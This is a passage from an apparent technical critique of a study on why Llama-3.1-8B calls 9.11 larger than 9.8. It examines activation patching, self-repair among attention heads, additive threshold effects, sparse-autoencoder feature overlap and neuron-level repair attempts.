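The same fault would do less harm to an attention-only transplant because it would overwrite only one term of the stream, and the text might well stay fluent. But the fault could also have produced the apparent correction. A reply such as "9.8 is bigger" takes several tokens, and the model chooses between "8" and "11" only after writing the decimal point. By then, the hook would be replacing layer 10's normal attention output on each new token with one that carries no information about the question. The donor's answer might then make no difference, which could be tested by using other donors. The conjecture doesn't explain why even-numbered heads succeed where odd-numbered ones fail.

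The code should settle whether this happened, through the lines that calculate the overlap, any condition that switches the hook off after the prompt, and the setting that controls whether the software stores earlier activations. If it stores nothing, it processes the whole sequence again at each step, and the hook would copy the same 17 positions each time. But Sandoval writes in the appendix that all interventions used nnsight, a separate library for changing activations, so it isn't certain which code produced the results. Someone rerunning the experiment could print the sequence length at each replacement. Comparing the logits after a single pass over the prompt would avoid the problem.

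### Right answers through unused pathways

Mixed states can also make an intervention look better than it is. Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that returns its input. For an input x, its three hidden units hold (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second would affect the output if it changed, but it is always 0, so the output always equals the third.

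Suppose the donor run has input 5, the recipient run has input 1, and we patch along a direction that combines the first two units equally. The recipient's hidden units become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch seems to have transferred the input, but the third unit, which normally carries the signal, is still 1. Copying all three units would also give 5, but through the third unit.

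Makelov and colleagues test for such cases in real models by removing the part of a direction that the next weights ignore, then patching again. If the effect collapses, they suspect that the direction was activating an unused pathway. Patching the MLP direction from GPT-2 small mentioned earlier reduced the logit difference by 46.7% before the removal and 13.5% after it. For a direction in the residual stream, the reduction was 140.7% before and 127.5% after, and other tests supported the view that the model uses that direction.

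Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, showed that this test can reject a plainly genuine direction. They applied it to the third unit of the tiny network, whose direction lies partly in a combination of units that doesn't affect the output. Removing this part leaves only 20% of the effect, so patching from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5. They also pointed out that the MLP direction had switched only 4.2% of answers, on a task where GPT-2 is right 91.6% of the time, and took this as a failure to find anything relevant. Makelov and colleagues had argued that the logit difference matters more, because several components that each close half the gap could together change the answer.

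The reply shows that the test can't prove a pathway is unused. It doesn't solve the problem in the example, where no input produces the state (3, 2, 1). The disagreement is partly about whether an intervention should show what can control the output or how the model ordinarily computes it.

Interventions often put a model into states that no input produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that swapping individual coordinates between natural activations will eventually create an unnatural one for almost any shape of the natural region. For example, if that region is a disc of radius r centred on the origin, it contains both (r, 0) and (0, r), but combining the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other gives (r, r), which lies outside. They also measured such departures in trained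 networks under three popular intervention methods.

Many departures from the natural region are harmless because they don't change what later layers compute. But Grant and colleagues construct a small network in which adding the average difference between two classes switches the decision for one input only because it activates a unit that is inactive on all natural inputs. Moving the patched state back into the natural region undoes the switch. In an extended version of the network, the same intervention appears to work in one context but produces a third, unintended answer in another.

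Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such routes in four language models of up to 7 billion parameters to test how often interventions take them. They made sure that the planted pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt, then used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction until patching along it gives the desired answer. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", 81% to 100% of the method's successes depended mainly on the planted pathways when these were of the more easily detectable kinds. On a task about verb agreement, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 small but reached 76% in Qwen2.5-7B.

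Liu and Chen's results for unmodified models are more reassuring about ordinary patching. They restricted later MLP neurons to the ranges seen in natural runs with the same answer and measured how much of the decision disappeared. When they had copied the full residual vector at one position, none of the successful patches relied heavily on neurons outside these ranges. But the check caught at most 2.6% of the wrong-mechanism successes when only the combination of neuron values was unusual, compared with 80% to 94% when a planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. It also covers only MLP neurons at the final position, so it would miss a pathway that runs through attention.

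Sandoval copied whole attention outputs rather than training a direction, so the transplant lacks the feature that most reliably leads to hidden pathways. But it put those outputs on the wrong tokens, which Liu and Chen did not test. Their check would be easy to adapt by keeping Llama's later neurons within the ranges they take in correct runs. If Llama still answers 9.8, the correction doesn't depend on driving individual neurons to unusual values. If it goes back to 9.11, the transplant may be working through computation that Llama doesn't normally use, although later layers could also affect the result by compensating for the restriction.

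## Why changing one head may do nothing

According to Sandoval's table of results, transplanting a single attention head never corrected the 9.11 error, but the study is inconsistent. A heat map caption gives even-numbered heads a 100% success rate when used one at a time, while the introduction says that no subset of the 32 heads works. The table is probably right, because only the table fits the finding that seven heads fail and eight succeed.

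A head may seem to do nothing because it is irrelevant to the task, because other components compensate when researchers remove it, or because it supplies only part of an effect that must reach a certain size before the answer changes. In the last two cases, the head can still be important.

### Heads that compensate for each other

The best-studied example of compensation is in GPT-2 small, on the task described earlier of naming Mary as the person John gives something to. Three heads, called name movers, help write the right name to the output. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) set the outputs of all three to zero. The logit difference between the two names fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, which makes the name movers look almost unimportant.

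When the name movers were removed, eight other heads, the backup name movers, made up for most of the loss. Their direct contribution to the logit difference roughly tripled, from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers but froze the backups at their ordinary outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57, so the backups' response was limiting the damage.

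This compensation, called self-repair, isn't limited to one task. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it on ordinary text in models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and LLaMA families. They replaced a head's output with one from unrelated text, then compared how far the right next token's score fell with how much the original output had directly added to it. If the head directly adds 0.5 and the score falls by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the original effect. This means no fixed correction can recover a head's true importance from an ablation.

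Some self-repair doesn't involve a backup head. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of self-repair to layer normalisation. Removing a head often makes the residual stream slightly shorter, so the normalisation divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions get larger. Suppose the correct token's logit is 10 and the removed head contributed 0.5 to it. If the remaining contributions grow by 2%, the logit becomes 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, which restores 0.19 of the lost 0.5.

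The heads labelled as backups also don't all behave alike. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) replaced head outputs with outputs from a prompt that repeats no name, rather than with zero. Four of the eight backups closely resemble name movers, but three of these four had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were disabled. Among the others, one head's effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers were disabled, and another switched from harming the right answer (−0.36) to helping it (+0.24).

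One of the three unresponsive backups is in layer 9, the same layer as the strongest name mover. All heads in a layer read the same residual stream, so none of them can respond to a change in another. The same is true of layer 10 in Llama, so if something compensates for a change to one of its heads, it must be that layer's MLP or a later component.

### Finding the backups

A backup head that contributes nothing until another head fails looks like an irrelevant head in the unaltered model. Gong and colleagues prove this with a small construction in which q is 1 while the main heads are present and 0 after they are removed, b is defined the same way for the backup, and the output is q + (1 − q)b. The output is 1 whenever q is 1, with or without the backup, and equals b when q is 0.

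Their method therefore tests every candidate head twice, with the main heads present and with them removed:

score(u) = E(change from removing u after the main heads) − E(change from removing u alone)

E measures the size of a change in the model's output. Suppose removing u changes the logit of token i by v_i, and the unaltered model gives that token probability p_i. Then E is the probability-weighted variance of the logit changes, the sum of p_i(v_i − v̄)², where v̄ is their probability-weighted average. A shift that affects all logits equally does not affect E, because it leaves the probabilities unchanged. A positive score means that u matters more once the main heads are removed.

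On the GPT-2 task, the method ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head with probability 0.941, where 0.5 is chance. The best of the standard scores that use only the unaltered model reached 0.665. As a matched control, Gong and colleagues drew 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that most resembled the name movers in depth, damage to the answer and overall change to the output. Removing these sets instead of the name movers gave 0.40, with a standard deviation of 0.13, so the backups show up only when the name movers are missing.

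Despite scoring 0.941, the method ranked only four of the eight known backups among its top eight heads. A simpler method, which looks for heads whose outputs grow and shrink together with those of the name movers in the unaltered model, scored 0.93, so these backups can be found almost as well without removing anything. This is consistent with the proof, which concerns scores that consider each head separately. In twelve tests covering four kinds of head, the score's rank correlation with measured self-repair was positive in eleven but averaged only 0.123.

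### What patching one head at a time leaves open

Even without backups, patching heads one at a time can miss interactions between them. Kadu and colleagues show how with two connected heads, A and B. Summarise their outputs by the numbers a and b, both 0 in the unaltered run, and suppose that B always recomputes its output as b = a. Here are two rival descriptions of how the model's output depends on them:

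output = a + b

output = a + b + 5a(b − a)

If the researcher patches A to 1, B recomputes to 1, and both formulas give 2. If the researcher patches B to 1 while A stays at 0, both give 1. The extra term is zero in every experiment that patches one head, whatever value the researcher chooses. But if the researcher patches both heads, setting A to 1 and holding B at 0, the first formula gives 1 and the second gives −4.

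The earlier figures, 30% of possibilities undetermined with two components and 71.4% with five, come from counting such terms. A cubic polynomial in two variables has ten coefficients. Patching one head at a time gives data along two lines, and a cubic along a line has four coefficients. The lines share the point where nothing has changed, so the data determine at most 4 + 4 − 1 = 7 coefficients and leave three of the ten undetermined. With five heads there are 56 coefficients, and the five lines determine 16 of them, leaving 40 undetermined.

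This count assumes that every connection is exactly linear. In 185 runs on three real models, Kadu and colleagues found that single patches always gave some information about every cubic term, but the information was usually weak. In 171 of the runs, the mean square of the interaction they predicted from the connection was more than ten times larger when they patched both components than when they patched only one.

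They also measured an interaction directly in GPT-2 small, which gave the median of 2.62% reported earlier. The first head in each pair was an S-inhibition head, which makes the name movers attend less to the repeated name, and the second was a name mover. Write Y(u, v) for the logit difference when the first head's output is u and the second's is v, with 0 standing for the unaltered output:

T = Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0) − Y(0, v) + Y(0, 0)

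If the two effects simply add, T is zero. T was small in the median run, but its largest value within a run was typically 17.4% of the name mover's typical effect. A replication on 24 new prompts also found small interactions, within limits set in advance. The comparison with unrelated heads was inconclusive because most of their values were too close to rounding error.

This interaction is small, even though removing the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times the expected damage. The experiments involve different heads. More fundamentally, Kadu and colleagues fixed the name mover's output at a chosen value, so it couldn't respond to the change in the earlier head, whereas self-repair depends largely on later heads responding. Two heads' outputs can therefore add up almost perfectly even if one head strongly affects the other's output. Heads in the same layer can't affect each other's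 outputs, so for layer 10 of Llama a simple sum is a reasonable first guess, though later layers could still combine the effects in other ways.

### Inserting a correct head

When several components produce the same effect, removing one important head may change little because the others still produce it. But this redundancy can't explain why inserting one correct head into a faulty run fails, because one correct component would be enough to produce the effect.

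Vaidyanathan and colleagues took the output of GPT-2's strongest name mover from a normal run and inserted it into a run on the prompt without a repeated name. This raised the logit difference by 2.575, the largest increase for any of the model's 144 heads. Replacing the head's output in the normal run with its output from the other run lowered the logit difference by only 0.294, ranking the head twelfth.

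If changing one head doesn't correct the 9.11 error, that therefore suggests either that several heads must be right together or that their effects add up and one isn't enough. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) calls the first case an AND gate and the second an ADDER gate. It proves that copying activations in either direction finds every part of an ADDER gate, but only inserting faulty activations finds every part of an AND gate.

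A researcher could classify the heads of layer 10 by transplanting each one from the correct run into the faulty run, and vice versa, and measuring the logit difference. A head whose effect adds to those of other heads would shift the logit difference in both runs. If a head works only in combination with others, its correct version would do little in the faulty run, but its faulty version would damage the correct run.

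### Why the eighth head can change everything

Sandoval interprets the jump from 0% with seven even-numbered heads to 100% with eight as evidence of "discrete computational modes", meaning that the whole network switches from one way of processing to another. But a sum of small, equal effects produces the same jump. Suppose the logit difference starts at −7.5d in the faulty run, and each of the sixteen even-numbered heads raises it by d. Seven heads bring it to −0.5d and eight to +0.5d. Greedy decoding always outputs the highest-scoring token, so adding the eighth head changes the answer even though that head contributes no more than any of the others.

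Heimersheim and Nanda warn that all-or-nothing measures can make one contributor among many look decisive in this way. Greedy decoding gives the same answer on every run, which also explains why no set of heads had a success rate between 0% and 100%. The absence of intermediate values is therefore not a sign of statistical robustness, though Sandoval lists it as one.

The same sum can account for the other threshold, the 60% of the attention pattern that the transplant had to replace. Assume that the experiment blended the donor's and recipient's patterns in all 32 heads, that each head's effect grows in proportion to the blend, and that the sixteen odd-numbered heads together lower the logit difference by 2d. Then a full transplant adds 14d, and the results come out as follows:

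| Transplant at layer 10 | Logit difference | Predicted answer | Reported result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One even-numbered head | −6.5d | 9.11 | Fails |
| Seven even-numbered heads | −0.5d | 9.11 | Fails |
| Eight even-numbered heads | +0.5d | 9.8 | Works |
| All sixteen even-numbered heads | +8.5d | 9.8 | Works |
| All sixteen odd-numbered heads | −9.5d | 9.11 | Fails |
| All 32 heads | +6.5d | 9.8 | Works |
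| 50% of the pattern in all heads | −0.5d | 9.11 | Fails |
| 60% of the pattern in all heads | +0.9d | 9.8 | Works |

I chose these values to fit the results, so the match isn't evidence that the heads' effects add up, but it does show that neither threshold requires a discrete mode. To decide between the explanations, someone would have to measure the logit difference while transplanting one to sixteen heads. It should follow a straight line that crosses zero between seven and eight heads if the effects add up, but change little up to seven and then take a large step if there is a discrete mode.

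A researcher could also transplant seven heads and then add each of the other 25 separately, to see what each contributes when the answer is close to changing. Computing time is no obstacle, since Gong and colleagues scored all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B in six minutes on one graphics processor, using 48 prompts.

### The trouble with "any eight"

A sum explains the jump easily, but it has much more difficulty with the claim that any eight even-numbered heads will do. There are 12,870 ways to choose eight heads from sixteen, and all of them must work, while all 11,440 ways to choose seven must fail. Call the heads' effects e_1 to e_16, from weakest to strongest. The eight weakest heads must be enough to close the gap, and the seven strongest must not be:

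e_1 + e_2 + … + e_8 > gap > e_10 + e_11 + … + e_16

If every effect is within a fraction s of d, this can always hold as long as 8(1 − s) is greater than 7(1 + s), so s must be less than one fifteenth, or about 6.7%. It can also hold for some less even distributions, such as one head much weaker than fifteen equal ones. It fails if two heads are half as strong as the other fourteen. It also fails with eight heads at 0.9d and eight at 1.1d, because the weakest eight add up to 7.2d and the strongest seven to 7.7d.

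Trained heads are rarely this similar. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for heads whose outputs are too small for the model to need on a given input. (Pedro Sandoval-Segura did not write the 9.11 study.) In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they could set 10.97% of heads to zero and keep accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, within 1% of the original. If layer 10 were typical, one or two of its sixteen even-numbered heads would be inactive, and two would be too many.

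This is only suggestive, since the share of inactive heads varies between layers and a head with a small output could still matter for the 9.11 question. But output sizes can vary widely within a layer. In OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, a model of similar size, 15% of heads had output norms below 46% of their layer's average on MMLU questions.

An attention head compares a query with a key at each position to determine where to read, then copies information from vectors called values. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in Llama-3.1-8B, a linear formula using the keys of five other heads explains on average 76% of the variation in a head's keys. Training produces this overlap, which is almost absent in a randomly initialised network. The overlap may be weaker evidence that heads are interchangeable than it first seems.

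The heads still differ in what they write. In OLMo-2, different heads drew their values from nearly separate parts of the residual stream throughout training. In Llama, reconstructing half the keys from other heads lowered average accuracy on mathematics tests by 1.97 percentage points, and reconstructing half the values lowered it by 4.30. Predictable heads also needn't be equally strong, because a linear formula can predict a key perfectly even if that key is half as long as another head's.

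The claim about "any" combination of heads may rest on a small sample. Sandoval describes testing every combination of one to sixteen heads, among both the even-numbered and the odd-numbered ones, with 50 trials each. That would be 131,070 combinations and more than 6.5 million trials, but Sandoval reports the total as more than 3,000.

If the tests covered only a few dozen sets of each size, they could easily have missed the exceptions. With eight heads at 0.9d, eight at 1.1d and a gap of 7.55d, only 65 of the 12,870 sets of eight would fail, and only 8 of the 11,440 sets of seven would work. Someone who tried 50 random sets of each size would find no exception about three times in four. So the reported result may be compatible with heads that differ by considerably more than the strict condition allows.

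### Do eight heads switch on five features?

Sandoval also explains why eight heads are needed, using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into many features, only a few of them active at once. In this account, a correct comparison requires five particular numerical features to be active, and each even-numbered head contributes to two or three of them. It takes eight heads to guarantee all five features, because seven guarantee only four.

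This can't be the whole explanation, because according to Sandoval, every set of seven heads fails. If the only problem were that seven heads don't guarantee five features, some sets of seven should fail, but others could still activate all five.

The account is in fact impossible if any one transplanted head that contributes to a feature can switch it on:

1. Take any seven heads. They fail, so at least one feature is off. Call it F. None of the seven contributes to F, so all its contributors are among the other nine heads.
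2. Suppose one of those nine doesn't contribute to F either. Adding it to the seven gives a set of eight that leaves F off. But every set of eight works, so all nine must contribute.
3. The contributors to F are therefore exactly the nine heads left out. A different set of seven leaves out a different nine, so it needs a different missing feature.

There are 11,440 sets of seven, so there would have to be 11,440 features. With only five features, at most five of these sets could fail.

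The explanation can still hold if a feature needs the combined input of several heads, but then at least one of the five features must depend on all sixteen heads. If instead each feature had a head that didn't affect it, we could set those heads aside, at most five in all, and choose seven from the rest. For any feature F, adding the head that doesn't affect it would make a set of eight, so F would have to be on. Since that head makes no difference to F, F would already have been on with the seven. This is true of all five features, so these seven heads would have worked.

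The surviving version is therefore close to the additive model, except that the threshold applies to a feature inside the network instead of the final answer. If one such feature decides the outcome and the heads' contributions to it add together, those contributions must again satisfy the any-eight condition.

The autoencoder could also make a gradual change look abrupt. The type Sandoval used keeps the 50 strongest features and sets the rest to zero, so a feature that grows steadily appears to turn on suddenly when it enters the top 50. Adding heads one at a time and recording the strength of the five features before this cut-off is applied would show whether anything in the model changes abruptly at the eighth head.

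## The surgeon's dilemma: when faulty and correct behaviour share components

Permanently changing the heads that cause the 9.11 error may also disrupt things the model gets right, if they depend on the same heads. Sandoval calls this the surgeon's dilemma: a small intervention leaves the fault in place, while one large enough to remove it damages other functions that use the same components.

To show that a fault presents this dilemma, a researcher has to count both the failing cases that each intervention corrects and the correct cases that it breaks. A failed correction isn't enough evidence, because the fault would also persist if the researcher had changed the wrong component.

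### Three ways to share a component

Bible verse 9.11 comes after verse 9.8, although 9.11 is the smaller decimal. As an invented example, suppose a user asks a model which number is bigger, 9.8 or 9.11, and which verse comes later. The logit difference (right answer minus wrong answer) is −3 for the numbers and +2 for the verses. One component pushes both answers towards 9.11 by 4, which causes the error on numbers but keeps the answer on verses right. Removing it changes the differences to +1 and −2, so the model gets the numbers right and the verses wrong.

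If the component is a single neuron equally active on both questions, turning it down hurts the answer about verses exactly as much as it helps the answer about numbers. But there may be a second neuron that is active only on verses and adds 1 to the right answer there. Turning the shared neuron off and quadrupling the second one gives +1 on both questions. The larger intervention works here because it includes a neuron that distinguishes the two cases.

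If the component is a head, it may write along two directions, one that affects only the numbers and one that affects only the verses. Removing only the first direction gives +1 and +2, so a smaller intervention works.

The head may also write along the same direction for both questions. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) tests for this kind of sharing in sign errors by checking whether the sign signal also moves correct answers. Removing an amount r along a shared direction gives −3 + r for the numbers and 2 − r for the verses. These always add up to −1, so they can't both be positive. Dividing the head into smaller parts doesn't help, and a larger intervention helps only if it brings in a signal from elsewhere that distinguishes numbers from verses.

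| What the two questions share | Intervention | Numbers | Verses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any of the three | None | −3 | +2 |
| Any of the three | Remove the shared component | +1 | −2 |
| One neuron | Turn it off and quadruple the verse neuron | +1 | +1 |
| A head with two directions | Remove the number direction | +1 | +2 |
| A head with one direction | Remove half of its output | −1 | 0 |

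Removing the whole component causes the same damage in all three situations, so a researcher who tries only that won't learn whether a different size of intervention would have avoided it.

### Features that both runs share

Sandoval's main evidence that the 9.11 error is entangled with correct behaviour comes from sparse autoencoders. At several layers, Sandoval listed the 20 strongest autoencoder features in a failing run and in a correct run, then counted how many appeared in both lists.

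| Layer | Shared features out of 20 | Did transplanting this layer's attention correct the answer? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 2 (10%) | No |
| 10 | 16 (80%) | Yes |
| 13 | 8 (40%) | No |
| 14 | 12 (60%) | No |
| 25 | 12 (60%) | No |
| 31 | 16 (80%) | Not tested |

According to Sandoval, the two runs separate at layer 7 and become entangled again at layer 10, where they use mostly the same features at different strengths. But layer 31 has the same overlap as layer 10, so high overlap doesn't identify the layer where the transplant works. Sandoval's attention transplants covered only layers 4 to 30, so we don't know whether layer 31 would work too. The successful layer has the highest overlap of the five tested layers in the table, but that would happen one time in five by chance. Sandoval's specifications describe an analysis of all 32 layers, and including the 26 missing from the table would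 make a much better test.

Sandoval uses high overlap to explain both why the fault resists repair and why the transplant succeeds at layer 10, and one caption refers to "the irremediable entanglement that enables targeted intervention". If high overlap is compatible with both outcomes, it isn't evidence for either.

The counts also need a baseline. Both prompts contain the same question, so they should share many features even if none is related to the error. Sandoval could have counted how many of the strongest features two correct runs share, for example on different pairs of decimals in the simple format. If that number is also about 16 at layer 10, the overlap is not specific to the fault.

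### One feature number, two layers

The dictionaries come from *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024), which trained 256 of them on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. They cover four sites in each of the 32 layers, with two sizes of dictionary per site. Each dictionary has its own numbering, so feature 25523 at layer 10 is unrelated to feature 25523 at layer 13. To compare layers, a researcher first has to match their features. *Mechanistic Permutability* (2024) does this by looking for features with similar weights.

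Sandoval's overlap counts don't have this problem, because both runs at a given layer can use the same dictionary. The problem does affect the descriptions of individual features. The main text lists features 25523 and 22441 under layer 10, where they are 1.53 and 1.64 times as strong in failing formats. An appendix lists the same two feature numbers under layer 13, with strengths of 15.1 against 9.8 and 4.6 against 2.8, or ratios of 1.54 and 1.64. Unrelated features are unlikely to match this closely, so Sandoval probably attached the wrong layer to one set of measurements.

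The two passages also contradict each other about what the features do. In the main text they detect the question format, while in the appendix they are "responsible for numerical processing". This contradiction matters because Sandoval attributes the error to format features overriding numerical ones.

The dictionaries could also have produced some of the swing from 10% overlap at layer 7 to 80% at layer 10. Sandoval doesn't specify which of the four sites the analysis used. If it used the residual stream, such a large change in what the two runs have in common would be surprising, because the stream leaving layer 10 is the stream that left layer 7 plus the outputs of six more submodules.

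Dictionaries of the same activations can differ greatly. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on one MLP of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed. Only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. Sandoval used dictionaries with 32,000 features, and He and colleagues also provide a version with 128,000 for every site, so someone could easily repeat Sandoval's counts with the larger dictionaries. If the low overlap at layer 7 then disappears, it came from the choice of dictionary rather than from Llama.

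### What overlap can and can't predict

Even a reliable count of shared components would be weak evidence about whether a repair is possible. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of two small models. Most features responded to only one of these concepts, but steering with the best feature for a concept often changed several other concepts too. Depending on the type of autoencoder and the model, the intended effect was on average 0.25 to 0.84 times as large as the combined side effects. Steering two features at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, so interactions between features didn't cause the side effects. Mueller and colleagues suggest that overlap between circuits may be a poor guide to whether two mechanisms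 are independent.

A fault may be repairable even when the failing and correct runs have high overlap. Two runs with the same features at different strengths still differ along some direction, and a researcher can intervene on that direction. Using Sandoval's figures, a researcher could lower feature 25523 from 15.1 to 9.8 and feature 22441 from 4.6 to 2.8 in the failing run, then see whether the answer changes. Sandoval reports no such experiment and acknowledges that the roles of the features, including the five used to explain the eight-head threshold, still need causal tests.

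A difference between failing and working runs needn't cause the error. Format tokens accounted for 75.6% of layer 10's attention output in failing formats and 59.4% in working ones, but the error remained when Sandoval varied this share from 40% to 60%.

Sandoval also ran an automated search for the connections that each answer depends on, and found the same primary connections for the right and the wrong answer. Sandoval describes this search as coarse-grained, and two answers to one question could easily use the same large components. But one neuron in layer 25 was five times as active for the correct answer, and another was four times as active for the wrong one. The apparent sharing therefore depends on the size of the units being compared. Sandoval doesn't report the effect of changing these two neurons.

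### The eight neurons

Sandoval attempted a small repair directly on eight other neurons, chosen from the 129,024 MLP neurons in layers 7 to 15. Sandoval subtracted each neuron's activation in the correct run from its activation in the failing run, at the last token of the prompt, and kept the eight with the largest differences. Sandoval then fixed all eight at the same value, starting at 0 and going down to −5 in steps of 0.25. At each step, Sandoval recorded how often the model gave the wrong answer and how often it gave anything other than a direct comparison of the two numbers. Sandoval reports the results only in a plot and counts interventions on small components among the failures.

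In a second experiment, Sandoval shifted each of the eight neurons towards its value in the correct run, by up to ten times the difference between the runs. This never corrected the answer. Sandoval calls the failure "strong evidence for irremediable entanglement", arguing that the neurons that cause the error are also the ones the model needs to handle decimals correctly.

A simpler explanation is that these neurons have little to do with the error. Sandoval lists ten neurons with their activations on the tokens of 9.11 in the simple and chat formats. Nine never exceed 0.18 in either format, and none changes by more than 0.12. If a neuron's activation barely differs between the correct and failing runs, shifting it from one value towards the other will do very little, whether or not the neuron is entangled.

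Sandoval's reading of individual neurons is also inconsistent. Sandoval describes one neuron, with a difference of 0.064 between the runs, as the only one of the eight with a "meaningful" steering value. Yet Sandoval considers another neuron's larger difference of 0.113 too small to be effective and takes it as a sign of entanglement.

The far end of the suppression sweep forces neurons so far from their normal values that the text could become incoherent even if those neurons played no part in correct comparisons. One of the neurons has an activation of 0.08 in the chat format, so a value of −5 is more than 60 times as large in magnitude and has the opposite sign.

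Sandoval planned a matched control, repeating the whole sweep with eight random neurons from the same layers. The appendix describes the control but doesn't give its results. If suppressing random neurons makes the text equally incoherent, the damage comes from the strength of the intervention. If it doesn't, the eight chosen neurons probably do something the model needs to write coherently.

The confusion over which prompt was correct affects this analysis too. If Sandoval used a prompt that fails, the subtraction compared two failing runs and was unlikely to reveal the cause of the error.

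Transluce, the research organisation that built Monitor, achieved the 21% reduction in errors that Sandoval mentions by turning down a different set of neurons, which respond to September 11 and Bible verses. It found them using Monitor, which groups neurons by the concepts they respond to and flags groups that seem out of place. Transluce and Sandoval both changed individual neurons, so the type of unit can't explain why Transluce's attempt partly worked and Sandoval's didn't. But the comparison isn't exact, because Sandoval's sweep used the chat format, which the online version of Monitor doesn't support.

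Transluce's result would fit the invented example, in which a neuron that helps order verses interferes when the model compares decimals. Permanently turning down such a neuron should make the model worse at questions about verses. Sandoval doesn't mention whether this happened, so it isn't clear whether Transluce's intervention avoided the dilemma or partly replaced one error with another.

### Making a model more or less entangled

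All these experiments take the model as it is. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) instead trained models with different amounts of entanglement and measured how hard each was to change. Unlearning means removing chosen knowledge from a trained model while keeping the rest, so it poses the same dilemma as repair.

The researchers trained six models of 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia. In every layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons for biology. During part of the training, biology articles changed only these reserved components. The researchers also switched the reserved components off for a random tenth of the other articles, so that the rest of the network learned to work without them. The six models spent between 0% and 100% of their training steps in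 this mode. In models that spent more steps this way, the final-layer activations for biology and for other subjects were further apart on all three measures.

Wybitul and colleagues then removed biology from each model with three standard methods. For the same amount of forgetting, they compared how much prediction error increased on the articles that the model was supposed to retain.

| Unlearning method | What it does | Cost in the least entangled models |
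| --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted gradient ascent | Trains the model to predict biology text badly and other text well | About 4 times lower than in the most entangled |
| Weight divergence regularisation | Pushes the weights away from their old values while training on other text | About 1.3 times lower, with overlapping error bars |
| RMU | Pushes activations on biology text towards random directions | About 4 times lower |

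This is the best evidence here that sharing makes a model harder to change cleanly, because all six models had the same data and unlearning methods. RMU changes the MLPs of only three of the 16 layers, so limiting the intervention to part of the network didn't remove the problem. But RMU's side effects were so small in every model, about a hundredth of those of weight divergence, that a fourfold difference matters less in practice.

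Wybitul and colleagues point out that the training procedure may have changed other properties of the models along with entanglement. One of their checks is somewhat reassuring. They measured the separation between two groups that the procedure treated alike: articles on subjects close to biology, such as medicine and chemistry, and articles on everything else. These groups also moved apart, but a quarter to a third as much as biology and the retained articles did.

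The results don't support calling these models "irremediable". Their entanglement varied by degree, and even the most entangled model could lose as much biology knowledge as the others, though with more collateral damage.

### Helpful and harmful dimensions in one head

In *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) found evidence that helpful and harmful parts of a single head may be separable. They tested LLaMA2-7B-Chat on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and steered one head in layer 27 whose output has 128 dimensions. Accuracy was 70.52% without steering and 73.70% when an existing method steered the whole head. They then steered one dimension at a time, trying every fourth dimension. Some lowered accuracy and others raised it, and steering dimension 84 alone gave 74.53%. Steering four helpful dimensions together raised accuracy further, but adding two harmful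 ones to the set lowered it.

Dimension 84 was the best of 32 tried, so part of its advantage may be luck. It beat the whole head by only 27 of the 3,270 test questions. If all 32 dimensions were exactly as good as the whole head, the best would still come out about two standard deviations ahead by chance. That would be enough to explain the 27 questions if, on roughly 5% to 10% of the test, either steering a single dimension or steering the whole head gave the right answer but not both. Feng and colleagues don't report this percentage, and they don't describe a separate set of questions for choosing the dimension.

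The gain over the unsteered model, 131 questions, is much less likely to be due to chance. If all 32 dimensions were useless, picking the best one would typically produce a gain that large only if steering changed the result on more questions than the test contains. So steering one dimension very probably helps, but this experiment doesn't establish that it helps more than steering the whole head.

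Feng and colleagues' full method selects dimensions by comparing pairs of examples, one with a right answer and one with a wrong answer, rather than by test scores. It picks the dimensions whose values are most consistently higher or lower for the right answer. In Gemma2-9B-it, steering at most 100 MLP dimensions raised average accuracy on five tasks from 78.21% to 83.96%. A matched control with randomly chosen dimensions reached 79.08%, which suggests that most of the gain depends on which dimensions the method selects.

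The method also requires choosing how many dimensions to steer and how strongly. In LLaMA2-7B-Chat, a full search for the best settings averaged 61.34%, and a quick search with 100 examples averaged 61.03%. The best competing method, which steers whole heads, reached 59.49%, so careful tuning explains only a small part of the advantage.

Steering helped less as the number of dimensions grew. On COPA, a test of commonsense reasoning, accuracy was 82.8% with fewer than 100 dimensions, 77.2% with 200, 73.2% with 500 and 70.8% with 1,000, the same as without steering. The larger sets also included dimensions that the method ranked lower, so these results don't separate the effect of size from the effect of quality. Sandoval's transplants had a similar problem, because size and location changed together.

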